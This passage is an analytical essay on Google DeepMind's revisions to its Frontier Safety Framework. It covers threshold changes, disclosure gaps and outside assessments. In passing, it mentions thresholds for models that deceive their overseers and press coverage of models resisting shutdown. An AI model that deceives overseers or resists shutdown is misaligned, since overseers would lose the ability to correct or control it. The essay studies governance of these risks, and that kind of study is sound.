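The columns are only roughly comparable. Google made some of the key-skills challenges harder before testing Deep Think, and later scored the Gemini 2.5 models at 6 of 12. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search. For stealth, it left out a challenge that earlier models had solved. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly much better than its predecessors at individual steps of an attack, but it couldn't yet combine them.

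Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard cyber challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, and both passed the cyber alert threshold. Google hasn't published the scores that set off its alerts, so readers can't tell whether Google raised the threshold between the two models.

### The biological alert and Gemini 3 Pro

Deep Think was the first model to seriously test the framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight internal and seven external experts tried to use the model for the steps an attacker with few resources would need. They then estimated how much it would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some steps.

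Google concluded that Deep Think had passed the CBRN alert threshold and couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL. It added filters, monitoring and limits on use, and said that its security already met RAND's SL2. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Google therefore treated the model much as version 2.0 required for one that had definitely reached the CCL, which was a good sign for both Google's caution and the procedure.

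Fifty-two days later, Version 3.0 redefined the CBRN CCL in terms of expected harm. In November, Google reported that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below the CCL. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not passed the CBRN alert threshold "under the updated FSF", and described the updated framework as better calibrated to real-world harm.

So a newer and generally more capable model didn't set off an alert that an older one had. The scores don't support the simplest explanation, that Gemini 3 Pro knew less biology. It did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, and about as well as they did on a test of virology troubleshooting.

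The tests by experts did produce different results. Experts tried to get more useful information from Gemini 3 Pro about each stage of an attack than Google had compiled from the internet. They found minimal uplift, mostly saved time. Outside testers likewise found that the model could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to others and sometimes made things worse for them.

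Google may have learned between August and November that this kind of help matters less than it had thought. It had also seen early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the internet alone. Such a trial is better evidence of real risk than exam questions. However, the change also made saved time count for less. The experts who assessed Deep Think had to estimate how much time an attacker would save, whereas Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro did not save enough time to add expected harm at severe scale.

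### Results under the older definitions

The CBRN alert for Gemini 3 Pro is the published result most likely to have been different under version 2.0. Google connected the result with the updated framework, and the model's knowledge had not declined. The practical difference was small, because Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with CBRN safeguards anyway. But under version 2.0 an alert would have required a response plan approved by a governance body, whereas Google described the safeguards as a precaution.

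It is unclear whether the new definition also changed a result at the CCL, because Google didn't specify which definition it used in its later analysis of Deep Think. If it used the old one, Deep Think was below the CCL under both definitions. If it used the new one, the revision may have settled a question that Google had left open in August.

A later finding makes it less likely that Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old CCL. Google judged in 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, had not reached even the CBRN TCL, which covers attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. A model that creates no material risk of a smaller attack probably doesn't help much with a mass-casualty one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the TCL is about risk while the old CCL was about ability, and Google made both judgements.

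The cyber CCL is harder to assess. Version 2.0 set the line at a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. Suppose each of the 12 hard key-skills challenges represents an equal share of that cost, and that a solved challenge costs the attacker nothing. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, so 1/12 of the cost would remain and the saving would be twelvefold, enough to reach the old CCL. Now suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the work on each solved challenge. The remaining share is

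1/12 + (11/12 × 0.1) = 0.175

and the saving falls to about 5.7-fold, which is well short.

The second figure is more realistic but probably still too high. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 75 attempts. The model also failed every complete attack, and version 2.0 compared the cost with what attackers could do using 2024's AI tools. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore probably below the old cyber CCL, though by an uncertain margin. Google was in a good position to calculate the margin because it had asked specialists to estimate the cost of each phase of more than ten real attacks and how much of each phase AI could automate. It did not publish the estimates or the resulting ratio.

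There is no later result to compare for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. Deep Think had solved every medium challenge in the relevant tests but only 3 of the 13 hard ones, and Google judged it to be below the CCL for such attacks. Google then removed that CCL in version 3.0 and retired the tests, which it said added little to the key-skills results. A later model could have reached the old threshold without Google having to report it.

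The other results would probably have been the same. Gemini 3 Pro was too weak on RE-Bench to have doubled the pace of AI progress, and Google assessed its stealth and situational awareness against unchanged definitions. Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration for Gemini 4 Argon, which also seems to fall short of a doubling.

### Did the thresholds move because models came close?

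The order of events looks suspicious. Google's models set off alerts for two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and in its next revision Google rewrote both CCLs in terms of its own estimates of harm. One of the alerts then stopped. Google had previously planned to add higher thresholds in this situation, which would have left the original ones in place.

However, version 3.0 changed most of the thresholds. Of the seven CCLs in version 2.0, Google reworded or removed five. If it had picked those five at random, the chance that they would include both of the CCLs that models had approached is

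5/7 × 4/6 ≈ 48%

so their inclusion is very weak evidence of a motive. A narrower comparison looks worse for Google, because the only two existing CCLs that it redefined by expected harm were the two with alerts. But they were also the only misuse thresholds in biology and cyber that it kept, and a company that wanted consistent misuse thresholds would have redefined the same two.

The other revisions don't fit the suspicion well. In version 2.0, Google rewrote the biological and cyber thresholds before it had reported an alert for either. Version 3.1 came eight weeks after Google published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had passed the cyber alert threshold according to ConductAtlas. In that version, Google left the cyber CCL unchanged but raised the security level it recommended for it. A company trying to avoid the burden of reaching a threshold would be unlikely to increase that burden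 just as its models approached the threshold.

Google also did not use the new definitions to remove its safeguards. It kept them for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports that the company had recently strengthened them across the areas the framework covers. Google could easily have avoided most of the trouble with Deep Think by declaring the model below the CCL in August.

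Google probably changed its CBRN definition partly because its models were approaching the CCL, though that is not necessarily a bad reason. Testing a definition on a real model is one of the best ways to find out that it is too sensitive. If Deep Think came close to the CCL while Google's experts doubted that it would lead to mass casualties, Google had a good reason to reconsider the definition. But a company that wanted to launch more freely would give the same reason, and the new definition relies more on Google's judgement than the old one did.

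### Summits, laws and better threat models

Other factors explain the release dates better than the test results do. Google published version 1.0 four days before it signed the Seoul commitments. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that version 2.0 came out a week before an international AI summit in Paris, which was the deadline the Seoul signatories had agreed to for publishing their frameworks. Its release also coincided with Google's own early-2025 deadline. The summits don't explain the timing of version 3.0, which appeared seven months after Paris.

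Regulation is a more plausible explanation for version 3.0. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 a week after version 3.0 appeared. The new version stated criteria for accepting risk and described risk assessment more fully, both of which help a company show a regulator how it makes decisions. The *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review similarly notes that version 3.1's clearer process makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

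These laws may have given Google a reason to drop the tenfold cost test, although they did not require it to. When a company is legally required to follow its own framework, including a numerical test creates legal risk, because an official can compare the number with the company's internal estimates.

Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that version 2.0 was a response to technical change. He pointed to models that become more capable by using more computing power while answering (inference compute), and to agents that use tools and carry out tasks for people. These changes would justify dropping the sixfold interval, since a model can improve in these ways without much extra training. They don't explain why Google took another 14 months to mention inference compute in its testing rules.

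Better threat models convincingly explain the new CBRN definition. By November 2025 Google had used case studies, published research and expert surveys to identify the scenarios in which a model might add severe harm, though it called its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain". Better threat models explain the cyber revision less well. Google's improved cyber research still measured how much a model could reduce the cost of an attack, as the old CCL did. Google removed the tenfold test even though this research should have made it easier to apply.

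A yearly review cycle can't explain the dates, because Google did not promise yearly updates until version 3.0 and has never waited a full year between versions. The gaps were 263, 230 and 207 days, or about seven to nine months. This fairly steady spacing suggests planned revisions more than sudden reactions to test results, but with only three gaps it could easily be a coincidence. Version 3.0 was also probably in preparation before Deep Think's results came out, since it followed them by 52 days, a short time for a large company to draft and approve a 16-page policy.

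Most likely, summits, new laws and Google's own review schedule largely determined when the revisions appeared, and experience with real models shaped some of their content. Nothing published shows that Google moved a threshold to release a particular model. But Google made this hard to check by changing the CBRN definition between two models and reporting each model under only one definition. Companies that change their accounting method normally restate the previous year's figures so that investors can compare them, and Google could similarly have assessed Gemini 3 Pro against both definitions.

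## How Google announced and explained the changes

Google DeepMind keeps all four versions of the framework online, but comparing them takes days, so most people rely on Google's own account of the changes. That account consists of two blog posts, a short addition to one of them, two footnotes and a list of six items. Google had promised in Seoul to explain changes in its approach publicly, and it gave some reasons, mostly for changes that strengthened the framework.

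### February 2025: three gains and two footnotes

In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed three "key updates": recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an "industry leading" approach to models that deceive their overseers. All three were gains. Google explained that it wanted to identify where strong security mattered most, that every critical capability deserved a thorough safeguards process, and that the field should prepare for deceptive models even though nobody knew how likely they were.

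Google slightly overstated one of these gains in the post. It wrote that it recommended a security level "for each of our CCLs", but version 2.0 recommends one for only five of the seven, leaving out the two for deceptive models.

In the post, Google urged every developer to do more on security. It didn't mention that it had removed the autonomy threshold, dropped the fixed testing intervals and softened the halt clause. It also left out the new statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on what other companies did.

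Google DeepMind explained two of the changes, replacing the fixed deployment levels and removing autonomy, in footnotes to version 2.0. Google's arguments in these footnotes have gaps, but the autonomy footnote is the best disclosure in any of the revisions. In it, Google stated outright that it had removed a risk domain and gave reasons that a reader could dispute. But only people who read the document closely would find the footnote, and a journalist working from the post would have missed it.

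Google published no note of the weaker halt clause or the changed testing intervals, though it did record a minor correction. In March 2025, it added a page headed "Updates and changes" to version 2.0, where it noted that it had corrected a link to its AI Principles.

### September 2025: "sharpened" thresholds

Google titled its post on version 3.0 "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". In it, Flynn and colleagues called the new version Google's "most comprehensive approach yet". They announced the manipulation threshold, safety cases for some internal deployments, "sharpened" CCL definitions and a fuller account of risk assessment.

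"Sharpened" is a poor description of the changes to the definitions. Most people would take it to mean "made more precise", but Google had removed the tenfold cost test for cyberattacks and the "2x" example for AI research. A careful reader might have suspected from Flynn and colleagues' defence of the narrower definitions that lesser threats had been dropped, but nothing in the post indicated that these included automated attacks on poorly defended organisations.

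The passage on misalignment is similarly misleading. Flynn and colleagues said that Google now provided "further protocols" for models that speed up AI research, but not that it had made the thresholds for deceptive models only illustrative. They also didn't mention that Google had stopped naming the councils and dropped the requirement that response plans be approved.

However, Google also left out changes that reflected well on it. It had deleted the statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on its rivals, extended the approval requirement to every external release, and introduced a yearly deadline for updates. The post mentions safety case reviews before external launches, but as an existing practice. If Google had only wanted to look good, it would probably have announced these changes, although announcing the deletion would have drawn attention to the deleted statement.

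### April 2026: the first changelog

Google announced version 3.1 by adding two sentences to the September 2025 post instead of writing a new one. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels in one and said in the other that the framework now described risk management in more detail. Neither sentence mentions Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI team member's review, points out that this was the only version without a press release.

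The document itself was more informative than before. Version 3.0 had a section headed "Past Updates and Changes" that listed the earlier versions and their dates but no changes. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind used the same section for its first itemised changelog, which has six entries:

- TCLs for CBRN, with a process for mitigating and accepting the risk
- the merger of misalignment and AI research into one domain, with a similar process for its TCL
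- Security Level 2+ for the three misuse domains
- more detail on risk management
- a description of internal governance
- a glossary

Rijo noticed that the changelog refers to CBRN "TCLs" in the plural, although the framework defines only one. That slip is harmless, but the changelog's omissions matter more. Google didn't list the change from a yearly update to a yearly review, or the switch from large-scale to high-risk internal deployments. It wrote that it had "incorporated" the old misalignment domain into the new one, which suggests that it kept the whole domain, but it had dropped the higher of the two thresholds. The entry on risk management doesn't mention the low-risk exemption or the other loosened testing rules.

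The changelog also explains little. The entry on Security Level 2+ gives a purpose, to protect against insiders and attackers outside government, but the other five entries only describe what Google did. Google did not go back and list the changes in versions 2.0 and 3.0, which removed far more than version 3.1 did.

### What Google disclosed

The table treats a change as announced if Google mentioned it in a post, a footnote or the changelog.

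| Version | Change | Effect | Google's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Security level for each misuse CCL | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
| 2.0 | Safety case at every misuse CCL, replacing fixed levels | Stronger overall | Announced with a reason |
| 2.0 | First thresholds for deceptive models | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
| 2.0 | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added | Stronger | Not mentioned |
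| 2.0 | Autonomy threshold removed | Weaker | Announced with a reason, in a footnote only |
| 2.0 | Threshold for biology experts removed | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 2.0 | Testing intervals removed | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 2.0 | Halt clause softened | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 2.0 | Adoption may depend on other companies | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 3.0 | Manipulation threshold added | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
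| 3.0 | Safety cases for some internal deployments | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
| 3.0 | Approval needed for every external release at a CCL | Stronger | Not mentioned as a change |
| 3.0 | Yearly update and compliance check | Stronger | Not mentioned |
| 3.0 | Adoption no longer depends on other companies | Stronger | Not mentioned |
| 3.0 | Threshold for automated cyberattacks removed | Weaker | Not mentioned |
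| 3.0 | Tenfold and "2x" figures removed | Weaker | Not mentioned, beyond "sharpened" |
| 3.0 | Thresholds for deceptive models made illustrative | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 3.0 | Named councils and approval of response plans removed | Weaker | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | TCLs added | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
| 3.1 | Security Level 2+ | Stronger | Announced with a reason |
| 3.1 | Glossary and governance section | Slightly stronger | Announced without a reason |
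| 3.1 | Security extended to tampering | Stronger | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | Acceptance criteria no longer only examples | Stronger | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | Low-risk exemption and extra condition for reassessing updates | Weaker | Not mentioned, beyond "more detail" |
| 3.1 | Yearly update becomes yearly review | Weaker | Not mentioned |

Google announced 8 of the 14 changes that strengthened the framework but only 1 of the 11 that weakened it. These totals are rough, because someone else might count different changes as major or divide them differently.

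### The "Silent Revision" study

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) reduced this problem by applying fixed rules to every commitment in a framework. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all the public versions that could still be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks, and anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two versions, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these revisions in detail, covering 710 commitments. The 12 include Google's revisions from 2.0 to 3.0 and from 3.0 to 3.1, but not from 1.0 to 2.0.

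Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, in wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Commitments with no counterpart in the older version counted as added. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Zhu classified a commitment as weakened if a change made it stronger in one way and weaker in another.

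For each material change, Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account identified only the commitment or the type of commitment, the company had partly announced it. Otherwise the change was silent. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

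lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 32 material changes in Google's revision of the framework from version 2.0 to 3.0. Google announced 8 of them, partly announced 11 and did not mention 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 75% (24/32), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 41% (13/32). The removal of the "2x" figure counts as partly announced because Google mentioned the Critical Capability Level (CCL) definitions but not that it had removed a number from one.

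| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
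| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight above | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 64% | 30% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

By the strict rate, Google's account of version 3.0 was the second least complete of the eight, after Microsoft's, and its account of version 3.1 was the most complete, probably in large part because of the changelog. Google's September 2025 post on version 3.0 announced 8 changes in 863 words, while its account of version 3.1 announced 14 in 358 words. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), and length was more weakly related to the rate (−0.24). But eight revisions are too few to settle this, and the 95% intervals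 for Google's two strict rates, 58–87% and 31–66%, overlap.

The results by direction are worse for Google. Zhu found 23 changes across the two revisions that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and Google didn't fully announce any of them. It fully announced 11 of the 17 that strengthened one. If direction had made no difference, the chance that all 11 announcements would fall among the 17 strengthened commitments is

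C(17, 11) ÷ C(40, 11) ≈ 1 in 190,000

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The real odds are less extreme, because one sentence in a post can announce several changes at once, but it would still be hard to put this pattern down to luck.

Other developers showed the same tendency less strongly. Across all eight revisions, the strict rate was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. The lenient rates were close, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the areas where they had loosened a rule about as often as those where they had tightened one, but they were less likely to make clear that they had loosened a rule than that they had tightened one, as the word "sharpened" illustrates.

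Zhu suggests that the people who write these accounts may just be keen on the new features, and doesn't infer that companies are hiding anything. That is plausible for Google, which also failed to mention improvements. Either way, readers get too favourable an impression.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the first round of coding, then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. A spot-check of 45 of the others led to one correction. Zhu then had the model repeat the whole task three times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model recoded those entries without seeing the earlier answers. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

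These two models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether a company had announced a change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, the distinction the strict rate depends on. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate is more sensitive to judgement, since Zhu's re-examination and the review that followed cut it from 53% to 30%.

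The study's main weakness, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements, and the other coders were all models made by a company whose framework is in the study. Classifying mixed changes as weakened also slightly favours the hypothesis. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, or 70% without the mixed ones.

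The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted by section, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate for the eight revisions fell from 64% to 49%. Every material change counts equally, so removing one item from a list counts as much as removing a threshold.

Zhu's analysis leaves out the revision from 1.0 to 2.0, which is its biggest gap for judging Google. Including that revision would probably have added several silent changes, but it would also have given Google some credit for its footnotes, because explanations inside a document count as part of the company's account under Zhu's rules.

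### What the law asks for

California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that a company can meet either requirement with a general description, without listing each change. "More detail on our risk management process" describes how Google changed its framework, but it doesn't help readers find the low-risk exemption.

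There is no sign yet that these rules have made companies more open. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Zhu rightly draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it tightens or loosens a rule, in a form that readers can check against the text. A marked-up copy, which Anthropic publishes for some of its revisions, would meet most of this need, but it doesn't show which edits matter or whether they loosen a rule. Google could have produced both the list and a marked-up copy for version 3.1 with very little effort, since its staff already had the old and new texts and the list would have had 27 entries by Zhu's count.

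### What the press reported

News reports on version 3.0 mostly followed Google's post. The framework had covered models that undermine human control since version 2.0, but Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the danger that a model might stop people from switching it off and presented this as a new addition to the framework.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation and shutdown* (2025) reported that the refined thresholds would help separate routine concerns from the most serious threats and trigger governance at the right time. The article didn't mention that Google had removed anything.

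iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* seems to draw on the framework itself, since it links to the document and includes details that aren't in the post, such as the recommended security level for models that automate AI research. But it too repeated "sharpened" and left out the lost cyber threshold. It also reported that Google had moved "beyond exploratory measures" on misalignment, although the relevant section of version 3.0 is titled "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)".

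Reporters covered the new version when it came out and could have spotted the missing threshold only by comparing it with the old version, so it would be unfair to blame them for not reporting it. When Google did publish a list, Rijo reported all six items and put Security Level 2+ in the headline, though Google hadn't mentioned it in its post.

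## How outside assessors scored the revisions

Several outside groups have graded Google's framework. One of them, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, gave it 20% both before and after version 3.0, although its researchers listed five changes that lowered Google's scores. The unchanged total reflects how such scores work more than how the revision changed the framework.

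### Ratings before version 3.0

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, when version 1.0 was in force. Chow (2024) covered them for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. Google DeepMind got a "weak" rating, and Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5.

In July 2025, with version 2.0 in force, Google scored 20%, which TIME reported was lower than in the first round. Semafor noted that Google had previously scored twice as high as Meta. Meta's score was 14%, so Google's earlier score must have been about 28%.

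SaferAI changed what it graded between the two rounds, so the eight-point fall does not by itself show that version 2.0 was weaker than version 1.0. In the first round it counted model cards and research papers, and in the second it looked only at the frameworks. Google publishes a lot of safety research, so it could have lost points even if its framework had stayed the same.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored low because it made few solid commitments. Google replied that the ratings didn't take all its safety work into account. That is true, but comparing two versions of a framework requires a score that excludes other safety work.

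The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out on the same day as SaferAI's second round. Its panel of six experts gave Google a D+ for its safety framework and a C− for risk assessment, which covers what companies have done rather than what they have promised. SaferAI supplied the analysis of the frameworks, so the D+ isn't an independent second opinion.

The Future of Life Institute later compiled an evidence sheet that covers version 3.0 without grading it. The institute notes that version 3.0, like version 2.0, doesn't explain in detail how Google identifies its CCLs. But it also notes that version 3.0 requires automated monitoring at the first instrumental reasoning level, where Google had previously written only that it "may" apply such monitoring.

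### SaferAI's 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment is Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), later retitled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It grades twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The researchers score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a practice gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that addresses it adequately but with important gaps gets 50%. The researchers then weight the criteria and combine them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

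One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Google's scores for version 3.0, from the latest version of the paper, are:

| Dimension | What it covers | Google | Median company | Highest score |
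|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they could cause harm | 22% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match | 21% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 27% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits and what the company discloses | 12% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
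| Total | | 20% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

Google is above the median on everything except governance, where only Magic and Cohere score lower.

The graders alone can shift a score on one dimension by three points. An earlier version of the paper gave Google 18% for risk analysis instead of 21%, although Google hadn't changed its framework in between.

### Five losses and an unchanged total

Google published version 3.0 while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could compare it with version 2.0. They list five changes that lowered its scores:

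- Google replaced a list of things to monitor after release, such as misuse incidents and further tests, with the general phrase "post-market monitoring".
- It changed "will" to "may" in the sentence about updating safety cases.
- It made the CCL definitions less precise.
- It allowed comparisons with competitors' models to support a decision to deploy.
- It stopped naming its governance councils.

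They give the direction of each change but not the earlier scores. The scale allows a rough reconstruction, though. It has no grade between 50% and 75%, so if a score fell to 50%, it must have been at least 75% before. The weights then show how much each fall took off the total. Monitoring of safeguards, for example, makes up 40% of a group of criteria that is itself 40% of half of one dimension:

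0.40 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.02

A fall of 25 points on that criterion therefore lowers the total by 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 points. The five changes affected four criteria:

| Criterion | Share of total | Score for 3.0 | Lowest possible score for 2.0 | Smallest loss in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | 2.0% | 50% | 75% | 0.50 points |
| Defining capability thresholds | 2.2% | 25% | 50% | 0.55 points |
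| Describing the acceptable level of risk | 2.3% | 10% | 25% | 0.35 points |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 0.8% | 10% | 25% | 0.13 points |

These losses total about 1.5 points out of 100. Rounding could hide up to a point of that, but Google probably also gained points elsewhere, most likely from the new manipulation threshold. One criterion, worth 5% of the total score, is whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature, and the graders include manipulation among those risks. Google now gets 75% on this criterion. If version 2.0 got 50%, the new threshold added 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 points, which made up for nearly all the losses.

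Stelling and colleagues chose those weights to measure how complete a company's risk management is, and leaving out a type of harm is a serious gap by that measure. Few people would choose the same weights to measure how tightly a framework binds a company.

Their list of changes is also one-sided. They leave out the new requirement to approve every external release of a model that has reached a CCL. They correctly note that version 2.0 didn't use competitors' models to justify deployment. But they don't mention that Google had made its adoption of the whole framework depend on other companies, a condition Google deleted in version 3.0.

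The paper's short profile of Google should be read with particular care. It praises the company for naming a large number of governance bodies, although Google had removed the names and lost points for removing them. It also marks Google down for dropping its early 2025 target date for implementation, but that date had arrived by the time Google published version 2.0, so there was little reason to keep it.

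### One sentence through the rubric

The change from "will" to "may" in the sentence about updating safety cases shows how a score can fail to reflect that a commitment is no longer binding. Suppose a new jailbreak works on Heron after Google releases it. Under version 2.0, Google would break its word if it never updated the safety case, but under version 3.0 it could decide that no update was necessary.

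To get full marks on this criterion, a framework has to do three things:

1. Describe systematic, continuous monitoring of whether the safeguards work.
2. Justify its confidence that the monitoring would catch a failure.
3. Analyse how the monitoring itself might fail.

The old sentence and its accompanying list partly met the first requirement. The new sentence meets it less well, and neither version meets the other two. Google still scores 50%, the joint highest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues call Google the most explicit on this point and quote the new sentence as evidence, but their list of changes treats the same sentence as a weakening.

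Both judgements can be right. Most companies write almost nothing on the subject, so even a vague sentence puts Google ahead of them. But Anthropic also gets 50%, and its policy requires it, for certain deployments, to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and to set up regular reviews. An auditor could prove that Anthropic had broken that rule, while Google's sentence is so vague that it is hard to see how Google could break it.

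Now imagine two clauses about Heron:

- Google will test Heron's safeguards every month and withdraw the model if more than one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds.
- Google may use any of a dozen monitoring methods. The framework describes each over several pages, with confidence levels and an analysis of how it could fail.

The longer clause could well score higher because it addresses all three requirements, while the shorter one addresses only the first. Graders would deduct points for the word "may", as they did with Google's sentence, but perhaps not enough to change which clause scores higher. A company could therefore raise its score by adding text that doesn't commit it to anything further.

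### Applying the criteria to versions 1.0 and 3.1

The rubric does better on testing intervals. Naver, a South Korean technology company, gets 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which are almost the same intervals that Google set in version 1.0. Google now gets 10% because it no longer commits to any particular frequency. Version 1.0 would presumably have scored close to 90%, or somewhat less because Google only "aimed" to keep to the intervals. A drop from 90% to 10% on this criterion lowers the total score by one point, roughly two-thirds as much as all five changes in version 3.0 combined.

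The scores also reflect the trade Google made on security in version 2.0. Google has the highest score of the twelve, 63%, for matching its capability thresholds with security targets, because it uses the RAND levels. But it scores only 25% for its security measures, compared with Amazon's 74%. Version 1.0 described concrete measures without assigning them to thresholds, so it would probably have scored higher on the measures and lower on the targets.

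Version 3.1 is newer than the version Stelling and colleagues graded, and some of its changes would deserve a higher score. It adds examples of measures for Security Level 2+, which give readers more detail about how Google would protect a model's weights. If the examples raised the score for describing those measures from 25% to 50%, the total would rise by about 0.7 points.

Other gains would be harder to justify:

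| Criterion | Score for 3.0 | Possible score for 3.1 | Why it might rise | Gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for deciding whether to proceed | 50% | 75% | Google describes the steps in more detail | 0.39 points |
| Escalation after incidents | 0% | 10% | Google mentions "escalation procedures" | 0.16 points |
| Public account of governance | 10% | 25% | Graders give extra credit for a separate governance section | 0.06 points |

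These three increases add up to about 0.6 points, which is more than Google lost when it weakened the rules on monitoring safeguards. But the governance section is three sentences long and names nobody, and the more detailed protocol includes the exemption for low-risk releases. A strict grader might refuse all three increases, though a more generous reading of the rubric could also support them.

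Graded scores are still better than a checklist because they show how strong a commitment is. For example, METR credits version 3.0 with conditions for halting development, while Stelling and colleagues give it 10% for its policy on pausing, a score that indicates a very weak promise.

These scores rate the text of the framework, not what Google does. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an internal council reviewed a safety case, but that review earns no credit in the scores. A company can also get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. xAI could still have scored well for that commitment. The researchers accept this limitation and argue that public commitments are a starting point, since outsiders can't hold a company to plans it keeps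 private.

### The verdict on version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, compares the texts without scoring them. It calls the update a "meaningful improvement", mainly because of the Tracked Capability Levels and the higher security standard. It also finds the risk management process easier to follow now that Google sets it out in five steps, from identifying a risk to deciding whether to accept it. The review gives its author's opinion, not GovAI's official position.

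Google appears to have kept everything in one framework, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations. The reviewer tentatively welcomes this. Version 3.1 is easier to judge because readers don't have to work out which of two documents binds the company.

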